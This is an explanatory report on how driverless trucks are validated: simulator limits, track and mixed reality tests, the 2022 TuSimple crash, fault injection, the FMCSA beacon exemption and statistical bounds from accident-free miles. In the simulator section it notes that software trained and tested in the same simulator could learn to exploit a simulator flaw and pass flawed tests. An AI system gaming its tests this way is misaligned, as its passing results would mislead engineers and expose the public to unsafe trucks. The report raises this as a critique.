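A simulator error can appear only in an emergency. Suppose a simulator lets a loaded truck brake at up to 5.2 m/s² on any road, the average that Lascurain measured on dry concrete. Nearly all highway stops are gentler than 3 m/s², so the simulated truck matches the real one in those stops, wet or dry, and even thousands of excellent paired scores from them would not reveal the error. In an emergency on wet concrete, a real truck brakes at about 4.4 m/s² and needs 96 metres to stop from 65 mph, while the simulated truck needs 81.

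Similarly, when a safety driver takes control, the recording shows what the driver did next, and the simulator has to estimate what the software would have done. Engineers have no real path to compare with that estimate, even though these are among the moments they most want to understand.

Engineers can reduce this problem but not remove it. They can test parts of the simulator at their extremes on a closed track, for example by measuring full-brake stops on wet concrete or counting the lidar returns from a black car at 250 metres. They can also keep the most difficult recordings out of the simulator's development and use them only to check it. Where measurement is impossible or dangerous, as with a panicking driver in the next lane, they can repeat the simulated test across the plausible range of behaviour. If a pass turns into a failure anywhere in that range, Lambertenghi and colleagues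 suggest treating the verdict as unresolved. For instance, a pass with one metre to spare is unresolved if the simulator may be wrong by 1.8 metres.

Training and testing in the same simulator makes the problem worse. Waabi does both in Waabi World, so its software could learn to exploit a flaw, such as simulated drivers who always give way, and then pass tests that contain the same flaw. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models was "the ultimate in hubris". Her criticism is strongest when validation uses no real data. Waabi's paired tests compare the simulator with real drives, but they cannot rule out flaws that appear only in situations those drives didn't cover.

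### What a credible simulator needs

Regulators have started to require evidence about the simulator itself. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which calls for validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers goods vehicles of all weights, but it does not bind developers in Texas, because the United States does not use the UN system of vehicle approval. Earlier UN guidelines recommended comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of a simulator in conditions those comparisons did not cover.

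No single realism score can meet that standard, because the accuracy a simulator needs depends on its use. A crude simulator may be enough for finding faults, since engineers can check each failure it produces. Approving software because it passed in simulation takes much stronger evidence. A useful record for a truck would therefore state the decision the simulation supports, the speeds, loads and weather in which engineers compared it with real driving, the worst disagreements they found, and how far outside those conditions they use it.

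The record also has to name hardware and software versions, because a new lidar, a retrained detector or a simulator update can change how well simulation matches the road. After such a change, the developer has to decide which comparisons to repeat. Lambertenghi and colleagues found no settled method for this decision. They propose testing a method by making controlled changes and counting how many wrong verdicts a partial recheck would miss.

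## Testing real trucks on closed tracks and supervised roads

Tests on a real truck reveal some errors that do not appear in simulation, because the brakes, tyres, wiring and computers behave as they will in service. But physical tests are slow, and developers cannot run millions of them. They stage rare or dangerous situations on closed tracks, and test in ordinary traffic on public roads with a safety driver.

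### Staged hazards

Aurora assigns each test to the track that best matches the relevant part of its operational design domain (ODD), using multi-lane tracks for tests at highway speed and tracks with traffic lights for tests at intersections. It also stages scenes of people lying in the road, which it has not encountered in public driving, and places them along the lane, across it and diagonally.

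A person lying across the lane 180 metres away appears about 40 pixels wide to a camera with 73 pixels per degree, like those used for TruckDrive. A person lying along the lane at the same distance appears only about 12 pixels wide. Both are about 6 pixels high. A detector may find most people in one position and miss most in the other, so testers should report results for each position separately.

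In a typical test, staff would place a soft dummy at a measured point and send the truck towards it at 65 mph, with a safety driver on board and an empty lane alongside. The log would record the distance at which the perception system began to detect the dummy continuously, when the planner commanded braking, and where the truck stopped. The team would then repeat the run at night, on wet asphalt, with different truck loads, and with the dummy in different clothes and postures.

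The distances are more informative than the number of passes. If the truck stops for the dummy in all 20 runs, its true failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. But if perception reported the dummy at an average of 190 metres, when the hard limit is 180, the margin is thin even though every run passed.

Aurora also trains its software on its staged recordings, so testers need dummies, clothes and places that are not in the training data. They can park the truck and compare the lidar returns from a dummy with those from a volunteer lying in the same spot.

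### Mixed reality on a moving truck

Staging a work zone with moving workers, cones and a traffic controller takes a lot of planning, and staff can't repeat it exactly for the next software release. Nobody can safely stage a drunk driver at all. Urtasun (2025), in *The ultimate driving test for AI*, gives these as reasons for Waabi's alternative, mixed reality testing, which the company had used for more than two years by July 2025. It works as follows:

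1. A real truck drives itself along a track while its sensors record the surroundings.
2. A version of the Waabi World simulator, running on the truck's own computer, generates virtual vehicles, people and debris, and works out how they react to the truck and to each other.
3. The program adds them to the live camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds.
4. The driving software processes the altered data, and the real truck brakes or steers.
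5. The truck's new position changes both the next sensor readings and the next step of the simulation.

The main advantage over simulation is that the truck's motion is real. On a wet track, the tyres and the surface determine where a loaded truck stops, whereas a simulator might wrongly let it brake as hard on wet concrete as on dry. The test also includes the actual delays of the computer and the air brakes.

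Mixed reality tests still depend on simulated sensor data. If the simulator gives a virtual black car stronger lidar returns than a real one would produce, the truck will detect it unrealistically early and brake in time. A mixed reality test is therefore strong evidence of how well the truck stops once it has detected a car, but its evidence about detection distance is only as good as the sensor simulation. The virtual drivers are also no more realistic than those in any other simulation.

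Urtasun names the cameras and lidar among the altered sensors but does not mention radar. If the radar data is unaltered, it shows an empty lane where the lidar shows a car, a disagreement that a real car would rarely cause. If engineers switch the radar off, they aren't testing the complete system. Virtual objects also have no mass, so the test can't cover a wheel striking debris or the truck's detection of a collision.

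Urtasun gives no measurements of how closely the truck's responses to virtual objects match its responses to real ones. Staff could check this directly by running the truck 20 times with an inflatable car on the track and then 20 times with a virtual copy, and comparing the detection distances and braking points.

### What interventions can and cannot show

Tests on public roads involve real drivers, who may not understand what the truck is about to do when it merges. The tests also depend on the safety driver's judgement. Aurora's safety drivers take over when they think an unsafe situation might develop or believe the truck is not behaving as designed, so many interventions happen before there is any danger.

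A useful log of an intervention includes the raw sensor data, the software version, the path the software was planning, and when, how and why the driver took over.

When Aurora replays an intervention, its estimate of what the software would have done depends on how the simulator moves the other vehicles. Suppose a car merges 20 metres ahead of a truck travelling at 29 m/s, and the safety driver brakes at once. In the replay, the software starts braking two seconds later, at 3 m/s². If the simulated car holds 24 m/s, the truck avoids it with 5.8 metres to spare. If the car holds 22 m/s, the truck hits it at a relative speed of 3.6 m/s. The recording cannot show which speed is right, because the merging driver never had a truck closing in from behind.

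Raw counts of interventions are a poor measure of safety. Suppose two developers each drive 100,000 supervised miles. The first has 40 interventions, and replay suggests that one of them prevented a collision. The second has 10, and replay suggests that three of them did. The second developer had a quarter as many interventions, but its software would have crashed three times as often.

A company can also halve its count of driver interventions without changing the software, by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over or by moving to an easier route. Waiting longer makes the testing more dangerous. The count also omits events that the driver failed to notice, and drivers may notice less as the software gives them less to do. A better report would state the instructions given to drivers, the number of collisions that interventions probably prevented, and the number of unresolved cases.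 Accident-free supervised miles are also hard to interpret, since the driver may have prevented accidents.

### The TuSimple crash of April 2022

On 6 April 2022, a truck using a driving system from the developer TuSimple was travelling on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. When they re-engaged the system, the truck veered left across the highway and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. Less than four months earlier, TuSimple had run a truck on Arizona highways with nobody on board.

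That August, The Wall Street Journal described the company's internal findings. The crew had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. A truck at 65 mph covers about 2.7 miles in that time.

TuSimple blamed the crash on human error and said it had grounded its fleet and changed the system so that this could not happen again. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that blaming people was misleading, because the system had turned the wheel. They argued that a crew should be unable to engage a system that is not working properly, that the truck should ignore commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old, and that the system should never allow so sharp a turn at 65 mph. The researchers have the better argument, because crews will sometimes restart a computer incorrectly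 and safe equipment has to allow for that.

This fault lay in how the truck stored and executed a command, so even a perfect score on every perception and planning benchmark would not have revealed it. A test of the engagement step could have caught it. In this test, engineers leave an old steering command in the system, interrupt the system, restart only part of it and request engagement. The truck passes if it refuses to engage. The engineers then send the steering controller a command with an old time stamp, which it should discard, and a fresh command that is too sharp for the speed, which it should limit.

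Even if the steering limit held the truck to a gentle sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², the truck would cross a full lane in about two seconds. The limit would give the safety driver a little more time, but only rejecting the command would keep the truck in its lane.

### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to check how the system responds. Aurora's fault management system runs continuous health checks, and engineers have decided in advance how the truck should respond when each check fails. Testers need to trigger each of these responses, first on a laboratory bench and then on a track.

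| Fault | How to cause it | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Cut power to the main steering motor in a curve | The backup takes over before the truck leaves its lane |
| Brakes | Disable one brake circuit before a stopped target | The truck detects the loss, slows and stops short |
| Main computer | Switch it off during a lane change | The backup completes or abandons the change smoothly |
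| Camera or lidar | Disconnect it, then in a separate test freeze or delay its data | The truck detects both faults and adjusts its speed |
| Fouled lens | Apply mud, with the washer tank full and then empty | The truck cleans the lens, or slows and leaves the road |
| Tyre | Release the air suddenly, first at low speed | The truck identifies the damage and pulls over under control |
| ODD exit | Increase artificial rain beyond the permitted limit | The truck recognises the condition and stops driving |

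How quickly a truck must respond to a steering failure depends on its speed, the curve and the room in its lane. If the steering motor fails just as a truck at 65 mph enters a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, and the wheels stay straight, the truck drifts outwards by about 0.42*t*² metres after *t* seconds. With half a metre between the truck and the lane line, it crosses the line after about 1.1 seconds. The truck has to detect the failure and switch to the backup well before then, because it also needs room to correct its direction.

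After some faults, the truck can keep driving, but only more slowly. If a brake fault cuts the available braking from 3 to 2 m/s², a truck that detects a stopped car at the 180-metre limit can no longer stop from 65 mph with 15 metres to spare. To keep that margin, it has to slow to about 54 mph, assuming the same reaction delays, until it can leave the highway.

Testers also have to check whether the truck detects slow faults that a human driver would notice. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions*, a commentary on breakdowns, notes that experienced drivers hear a tyre losing pressure, feel a brake pulling and smell failing electrics. A driverless truck needs an instrument to detect each of these faults, and a test that ends when a tyre bursts does not show whether the truck could have detected the leak an hour earlier.

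Backups can fail unnoticed too. Suppose a backup steering system fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If technicians test it every 1,000 hours, a failure will go unnoticed for about 500 hours on average, so there is roughly a 5% chance that the backup is broken at any given moment. If the truck tests it every 20 hours, the chance falls to 0.1%. Passing a fault test with a freshly checked backup is therefore little evidence that a truck would pass with a backup nobody has tested for months.

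Waabi ran its trucks with nobody on board on a track near Phoenix in October 2025. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) explains that the company first installed duplicate power distribution, computing, steering and braking in a small development fleet, because truck makers had not finished validating their own redundant vehicles. The document reports safe runs from start to finish but does not list the faults Waabi injected. The production trucks will have different hardware, so engineers would need to repeat the fault tests on them.

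### Where to stop, and who helps

When a truck has a fault, its driving system has to choose between stopping on the shoulder and stopping at a preferred pullover, such as one of the frontage roads that Aurora uses. Aurora's truck continues its route if the fault clears on the way to a pullover, but a remote assistance specialist has to approve the restart if the truck has already stopped.

Whether a truck should drive on to a pullover or stop on the shoulder depends on the fault. Suppose a truck has lost its main steering, and its backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each hour. Driving four miles to a pullover at 45 mph carries a chance of about 1 in 110,000 of losing steering altogether. If the truck waits 45 minutes on the shoulder of a road carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, 1,125 vehicles will pass it. If one pass in 100 million ends in a collision with the truck, the risk is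 about 1 in 89,000. These figures are illustrative, and the two risks are so close that a longer drive or a faster rescue would reverse the choice. If the fault is a dead side camera, the truck should usually continue to the pullover.

Tests should trigger the same fault at different distances from an exit, on a bridge with no shoulder, and beside a shoulder already occupied by another vehicle. They should also include a second fault during the pullover, since one could occur during a manoeuvre that lasts five minutes.

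Remote assistance needs its own tests. Waabi's remote staff give high-level instructions, such as a new route, but the company does not rely on them for anything safety-critical, because a network can be slow or fail. To check that the truck does not depend on the connection, a tester can cut it as the truck starts to pull over. The truck should stop where it would have with the connection working.

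An operations centre that responds well to one truck may not cope when a whole fleet needs help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disrupted more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis, and a 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's line for emergency services, according to FreightWaves. A sudden storm could stop every driverless truck on I-45 within minutes. An operations centre can rehearse for that by sending staff dozens of simulated alerts at once and timing their responses, including to calls from police.

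### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A truck may leave its ODD in a way that rain gauges and maps don't detect, for instance by meeting a scene unlike anything in its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest version treats an input as unfamiliar when the network's output has low confidence. More elaborate versions compare the network's internal signals with those that training images produced, or train on road scenes into which engineers have pasted odd objects.

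Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of strange items, then measure how many ordinary ones it wrongly flags. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public test from 2021 that uses photographs of strange objects on and near roads, the simple confidence method flags about 70% of ordinary pixels at that setting. The best later methods flag under 5%.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would be too high for a truck that stopped at every alarm. The 231 miles that Bot Auto covered from Houston take about 12,800 seconds at 65 mph, so a monitor that makes one decision a second would raise about 128 false alarms on the trip. If a strange scene occurs once in 100,000 seconds and the monitor catches 95% of them, only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. The truck can slow slightly and save the recording after a brief alarm, and pull over only when an alarm persists and concerns its own lane.

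A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss perception errors and raise alarms when perception is correct. A purple tanker may look unfamiliar to the network, which still detects it correctly. A black car at night may look like empty road, a familiar scene, so the monitor raises no alarm. The most useful test of a monitor therefore measures how many of perception's actual failures it catches in time. If perception reported 200 stopped vehicles too late and the monitor raised an alarm in time for 90 of them, it covered 45% of the dangerous cases, regardless of its score on a public benchmark.

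### Warning traffic without a driver

A stopped truck has to warn approaching drivers. Federal rules require a human driver to switch on the hazard lights and set out triangles or flares within ten minutes. Usually one goes about 10 feet behind the truck, another about 100 feet behind, and a third about 100 feet in front. Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver has to put one up to 500 feet away, which gives a driver approaching at 65 mph about five more seconds of warning.

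Waymo and Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. Two studies supported the request. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, with funding from Waymo, observed 48 drivers on a test track. Aurora observed more than 7,000 passing vehicles on I-45. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused the request in December 2024, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) sets out the weaknesses in the evidence:

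- On the track, 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck with beacons after a curve in daylight, compared with 12 of 12 for triangles.
- Aurora's study found slightly more responses to beacons overall, but fewer in five of eight situations, and it tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes.
- Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself.
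- People switched on the lights in both studies, which left open whether an automated truck would do so in time.

Aurora sued, then withdrew the case after FMCSA granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. FMCSA (2026) explained in a letter to Aurora that the waiver was narrower than the original request. It kept the trucks mainly to interstates, where sharp curves are rare, and it set a standard for the lights and required redundant power. The agency also argued that nobody had established how much warning triangles improve safety.

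That argument weakens the case for the old rule, but it does little to show that beacons work. If drivers respond similarly to both devices, both may be effective or neither may be. The operating record from the first three months of the waiver adds little, because the beacons were on for less than 10 hours in total. In that period, 34 Aurora trucks covered more than 500,000 miles without a fault in the beacons or a collision while using them, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). If a truck with triangles were hit once in 10,000 hours on the shoulder, and beacons made a collision ten times as likely, there would still be a 99% chance of seeing none in 10 hours.

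The five-year exemption of October 2026 covers Aurora and any other Level 4 operator that notifies the agency and certifies that it meets the conditions. The agency relied partly on findings that drivers began to brake or change lanes farther from a truck with beacons, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026). Trucks that carry hazardous loads or passengers do not qualify. The exemption's other main conditions, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), cover the beacons and reporting. The beacons must face forwards and backwards and come on within five minutes of a stop, with the hazard lights still working. Operators must report within five days any crash that involves required use of the beacons, and file an annual report.

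The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objected that the studies did not cover the range of weather, roads and traffic that trucks meet. One commenter quoted in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) argued that the main value of triangles is the distance at which they warn drivers. A beacon on the cab of a truck with a 53-foot trailer is about 47 metres farther from approaching traffic than a triangle 100 feet behind the trailer. Around a blind bend, the beacon therefore gives a driver at 65 mph about 1.6 seconds less warning, and the difference grows if the triangle would have stood farther back. On a straight road at night, the high flashing light may well be the better warning, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to place it.

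The association also asked what happens if the truck lies on its side or the lights fail. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, and that it had no data showing that beacons fail more often, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). A van driver challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court, which refused in October to suspend them while it considered the case.

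A developer can answer part of the objection with its own tests. Engineers can cut the truck's main power during a pullover and time how long the beacons take to come on. They can also park the truck beyond a bend with different trailers attached, drive towards it, and record where the light first becomes visible.

### Two routes to an empty cab

Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025, some with a person in the back seat and some with nobody on board, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). On 16 May it announced that a person would return to the front seat, as the truck maker Paccar had asked, and it kept one there as it extended its routes to Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix. The front seat is empty again in the International trucks. Removing the person from the front seat therefore depended on the truck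 maker's confidence in its vehicle as well as Aurora's confidence in its software.

Kodiak first ran trucks with empty cabs at low speed in the Permian Basin, so a mistake would do less harm. Over four years it also delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with a safety observer in the cab, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). How strongly those loads support the safety of the planned driverless runs for IKEA depends on how often the observer had to take over and what the truck would have done otherwise.

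## Calculating what accident-free miles can show

Miles driven without a safety driver are the most direct evidence of how safe a truck is, but they accumulate slowly. Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025 (FreightWaves, *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*), 250,000 by January 2026 (company announcement in Phoenix Chamber, *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes*, 2026) and 500,000 by 23 September 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug*, 2026). Aurora (2026) describes its record as "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions".

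### The bound for zero events

Assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − *λ*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. For small *λ* this is almost exactly exp(−*λn*), where exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. The bound is the crash rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

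exp(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* accident-free miles, the true accident rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For Aurora's 500,000 miles, that limit is 6 events per million miles, or one every 167,000 miles. The true rate may be much lower, but the miles alone cannot show it. Bot Auto's single 231-mile delivery rules out only crash rates higher than about one every 77 miles.

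If crashes have happened, the numerator rises. It is about 4.7 for one crash, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

### How often trucks crash with human drivers

Large trucks drove 329.6 billion miles in the United States in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The National Safety Council's *Large Trucks*, which uses NHTSA data, reports that 120,724 large trucks were in crashes that injured someone that year. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 5,340 deaths in large-truck crashes. FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025* (2026) cites FMCSA data showing 168,118 crashes and a lower death count, 4,868. FMCSA generally counts a crash only if someone dies, someone needs treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle needs towing.

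Dividing these counts by the miles gives the human baselines.

| Event | Human rate per million truck miles | Expected in 500,000 miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in FMCSA's count | 0.51 | 0.26 | 5.9 million |
| Truck involved in an injury crash | 0.37 | 0.18 | 8.2 million |
| Death, FMCSA's count | 0.0148 | 0.007 | 203 million |
| Death, IIHS's count | 0.0162 | 0.008 | 185 million |

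Aurora's bound of 6 per million miles is about 16 times the human rate for injury crashes and about 400 times the human rate for deaths. A fleet with average human drivers would have an 83% chance of covering 500,000 miles without an injury crash and a more than 99% chance of covering them without a death. Aurora's record does rule out very bad software, because trucks that injured someone every 100,000 miles would have less than a 1% chance of a clean record. But the record is not enough to show whether Aurora's trucks are safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

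### Two hundred million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, brought this argument into the debate on self-driving vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American rate for all vehicles was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years.

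For trucks, a human rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles gives a requirement of 200 million miles without a death. If 200 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would cover 40 million miles a year and reach that total in five years. Aurora now expects to have 200 trucks by the end of February 2027, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

Aurora says its trucks average more than 225,000 miles a year, so the assumed distance looks reasonable, but its driverless mileage has grown more slowly than that. *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that 10 of the company's 30 trucks ran without a driver in early 2026. At 225,000 miles a year each, those ten trucks would have covered 1.5 million miles between January and September, but the driverless total rose by about 250,000. The company's average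 presumably includes supervised miles or covers only its busiest trucks. At the pace of those ten trucks, 200 trucks would need about 27 years.

The 200-million-mile figure is optimistic because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet as safe as the average human driver would average about three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. The chance of none would be 22% for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. If one death occurred, a fleet would need about 316 million miles to support the same claim.

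A company can therefore prove a low death rate only by running a large fleet for years after launch, while the public bears the risk that the rate is not low.

### Why real records are harder to read

The calculation treats the truck as one unchanging system, but Aurora issued four major software releases between April 2025 and early 2026. Jacobs describes the first as supporting daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later ones added night driving and the road to El Paso, then more varied terrain and climate. Counting only the miles since January 2026, about 250,000, as evidence about the current software doubles the bound to 12 per million. The trucks that Aurora introduced in July have driven even fewer miles. Older miles should still count, since most of the software's behaviour probably survives an update, but at less than full value.

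Restarting the count after each crash is worse, because it makes a clean record almost inevitable over enough miles. A truck that crashes 5 times per million miles has only an 8% chance of covering the next 500,000 without a crash. Over 10 million miles, it will crash about 50 times but have about a 99% chance of at least one crash-free stretch longer than 500,000 miles. A developer that reset its counter after every crash, on the grounds that it had fixed the cause, could eventually announce half a million accident-free miles. Aurora counts from its launch, which avoids this problem.

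Miles on one kind of road or in one kind of weather are weak evidence about others. Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Phoenix Chamber, so its early miles came disproportionately from good weather, while the human figures include rain, fog and ice. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for each condition, but these bounds are much looser. If 50,000 of the 500,000 miles were in rain, the bound for rain alone would be 60 events per million miles.

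The word "attributed" also leaves out collisions that Aurora considers someone else's fault, while the national figures include every truck in a crash, whoever caused it. If other road users caused half of the human truckers' injury crashes, the matching baseline would be 0.18 per million miles instead of 0.37, and the clean miles needed would double to about 16 million. It is better to count all collisions on both sides, because fault is a matter of judgement and a truck that brakes unnecessarily can lead to crashes that are legally someone else's fault.

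The driverless miles also include trips with an observer in the driver's seat, as most trips had between May 2025 and July 2026. If an observer prevented even one collision, the count of collisions for the software alone would be one instead of zero, and the bound would rise from 6 to 9.5 per million. Only someone with access to Aurora's logs could check whether that happened.

### Choosing a fair human baseline

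In these statistics, a large truck is any truck over 10,000 pounds, so the figures include both city delivery trucks and highway tractor-trailers. A fair baseline weights the human crash rate on each type of road by the driverless fleet's share of miles there. In a hypothetical example, human truck drivers have 0.3 injury crashes per million miles on interstates and 0.9 on other roads, and they drive equal miles on each, so their average is 0.6. A driverless fleet that drives 95% of its miles on interstates should be compared with a baseline of 0.33. If the fleet's own rate is 0.45, it is 25% below the human average but 36% above the rate for human drivers on the same mix of roads. The baseline should be weighted by time of day and weather in the same way.

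Crash reporting also differs, because a driverless truck records every scrape, while two human drivers may exchange details and never call the police. Comparing minor crashes therefore makes the driverless truck look worse than it is, so the comparison should include only crashes serious enough that both sides reliably report them. Even counts of serious crashes disagree. The National Safety Council estimates that 120,724 trucks were in injury crashes, but FleetOwner reports FMCSA's total as 74,314 injuries, so the two cannot be counting the same set of crashes.

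The human baseline also changes. The rate at which trucks were involved in injury crashes rose 5.7% in 2024, according to the National Safety Council.

The human death rate also includes people killed inside the trucks. Of the 5,340 people killed in 2024, 920 were in large trucks, according to IIHS. A truck with nobody on board would have a lower death rate even if its software drove exactly like a human, which is a benefit but not evidence of good driving. Excluding the 920 deaths lowers the human rate to about 1.34 per 100 million miles and raises the distance needed from 185 million to about 223 million miles.

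### What federal crash reports record

Outsiders who want to count every collision can start with the crash reports that NHTSA has collected since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which names 106 companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company must report a crash on a public road, regardless of fault, if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. This includes crashes in which the vehicle touched nothing but contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking suddenly.

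Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. They report lesser crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved. A company therefore doesn't have to report a car bumping its parked driverless truck if the damage is minor. The order also doesn't cover collisions on private oilfield roads.

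The reports show whether the vehicle was inside its ODD but not how many miles the fleet drove. NHTSA publishes them monthly with some details removed. Several commenters asked for more data, but the agency declined to add fleet mileage because it uses the order as an early warning of defects and did not design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also declined to require independent verification or reports of near misses. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, so a fleet with no report could have driven safely or hardly driven.

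An outsider can still estimate a rough crash rate by taking the crashes of one company's heavy trucks, removing those that happened with a safety driver on board, and dividing the number left by the driverless miles the company announced for the same period. The five-day crashes are the best ones to use because their criteria are close to FMCSA's, so the human baseline would be about 0.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 2 million miles.

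Wiacek counted 37 heavy-vehicle crashes up to June 2025, but these cannot be turned into a crash rate. Regular driverless service on highways had begun only two months earlier, so nearly all of the crashes must have involved supervised trucks. The analysis also breaks down crash types only for light vehicles.

Public accounts describe few of these collisions in detail. Apart from the TuSimple truck that hit a barrier in April 2022, the best-known case happened a month later on I-45 near Ennis, Texas. A truck from Waymo Via, Waymo's freight arm at the time, was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel when a passing truck moved into its lane. *Behind the scenes of Waymo’s worst automated truck crash* describes the crash as a hit-and-run with moderate injuries, and as the most serious crash of a self-driving truck up to then.

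Aurora has published one case of its own, *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe*, in which a vehicle veered into the left side of an Aurora trailer at more than 65 mph between Fort Worth and El Paso. The software had detected the vehicle and planned to move onto the shoulder. After the impact, the operator on board took control, slowed down and pulled over. Aurora says the software would do this itself with nobody on board, but this collision did not test that because the operator took over.

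All three trucks had people on board, so none of these crashes is directly relevant to the driverless count. A count limited to collisions attributed to the automated truck would also exclude two of them.

### Learning more from fewer miles

Developers can shorten the wait by measuring something that happens more often than deaths. Every such method replaces missing miles with an assumption.

Less severe crashes are the simplest substitute for deaths. Human-driven trucks are involved in about 25 injury crashes for every death in FMCSA's count. If the same ratio held for driverless trucks, 8.2 million clean miles would be enough to suggest parity with human drivers on deaths as well as injuries. But automated vehicles may have a different mix of crashes. The vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the ADS-engaged crashes that Wiacek analysed. Software that avoids most small collisions could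 still, very rarely, fail to detect a stopped car and hit it at full speed, which would give it a low injury count but a high death rate. Injury crashes are still the most convincing substitute because they measure actual harm.

Near misses are more common still. For each encounter, engineers can record the shortest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed and reaches zero when the vehicles touch. They can then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict floods, to fit a curve to the smallest values and extend it to values that nobody has yet observed.

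In a worked example, a fleet records 400 encounters in 500,000 miles in which the time to collision fell below 2 seconds, typically by about 0.2 seconds. If the tail of the curve is a simple exponential, the chance that such an encounter ends in contact is exp(−2/0.2), or about 1 in 22,000. That gives 0.036 collisions per million miles. The general formula for the chance has a shape parameter, *ξ*:

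(1 + *ξ* × 2/0.2)^(−1/*ξ*)

With 400 near misses, engineers can estimate *ξ* only to within about ±0.1, so the data are compatible with *ξ* = 0.1 and *ξ* = −0.1 as well as *ξ* = 0. At *ξ* = 0.1, the chance that a near miss becomes a collision is about 1 in 1,000, and the estimate is 0.78 collisions per million miles, more than twenty times the estimate at *ξ* = 0. At *ξ* = −0.1, the curve reaches zero exactly at the point of contact, so the estimate is zero collisions.

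The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for cut-ins but not for crashes with cars that perception never detects, because increasingly close near misses do not precede those crashes. The truck's log would not contain a time to collision for an undetected car, so engineers need to measure near misses with separate software that runs on the recorded sensor data.

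Driving scores depend on a similar assumption. Kodiak's system scored 98 out of 100 in a risk assessment by Nauto, a fleet safety company, and tied for the highest score in an evaluation of more than 1,000 fleets, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Such a score predicts crashes only to the extent that high-scoring fleets have been shown to crash less, and a link established for human drivers may not hold for software. Hard-braking rates, which companies also monitor after launch, have the same weakness.

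### Adding earlier evidence with Bayes' rule

By launch day, developers already have results from simulation, track tests and supervised miles. The simulation results include crash rates estimated by importance sampling. Developers can use Bayes' rule to combine this earlier evidence with the driverless record.

The engineers first state how plausible they consider each crash rate *λ* before launch. A convenient choice is a curve proportional to exp(−*bλ*), which makes low rates more plausible than high ones. The chance of *n* clean miles is exp(−*λn*). Multiplying the two gives the updated curve:

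exp(−*bλ*) × exp(−*nλ*) = exp(−(*b* + *n*)*λ*)

The earlier evidence therefore counts as *b* additional accident-free miles, and the 95% bound becomes 3/(*b* + *n*). When *b* = 0, this is the ordinary zero-event bound, 3/*n*.

For example, if tests make a company's engineers 95% confident that the truck will have fewer than 1 injury crash per million miles, that evidence is equivalent to 3 million miles without an injury crash. After 500,000 miles on the road without one, the bound falls to 3/3.5 million, or 0.86 per million. After 5.2 million, it reaches 0.37, the human rate. Reaching that bound without the test evidence would take 8.2 million miles. If the truck instead had one injury crash in its first 500,000 miles, the bound would rise to 4.7/3.5 million, or 1.4 per million, which is higher than the bound before launch.

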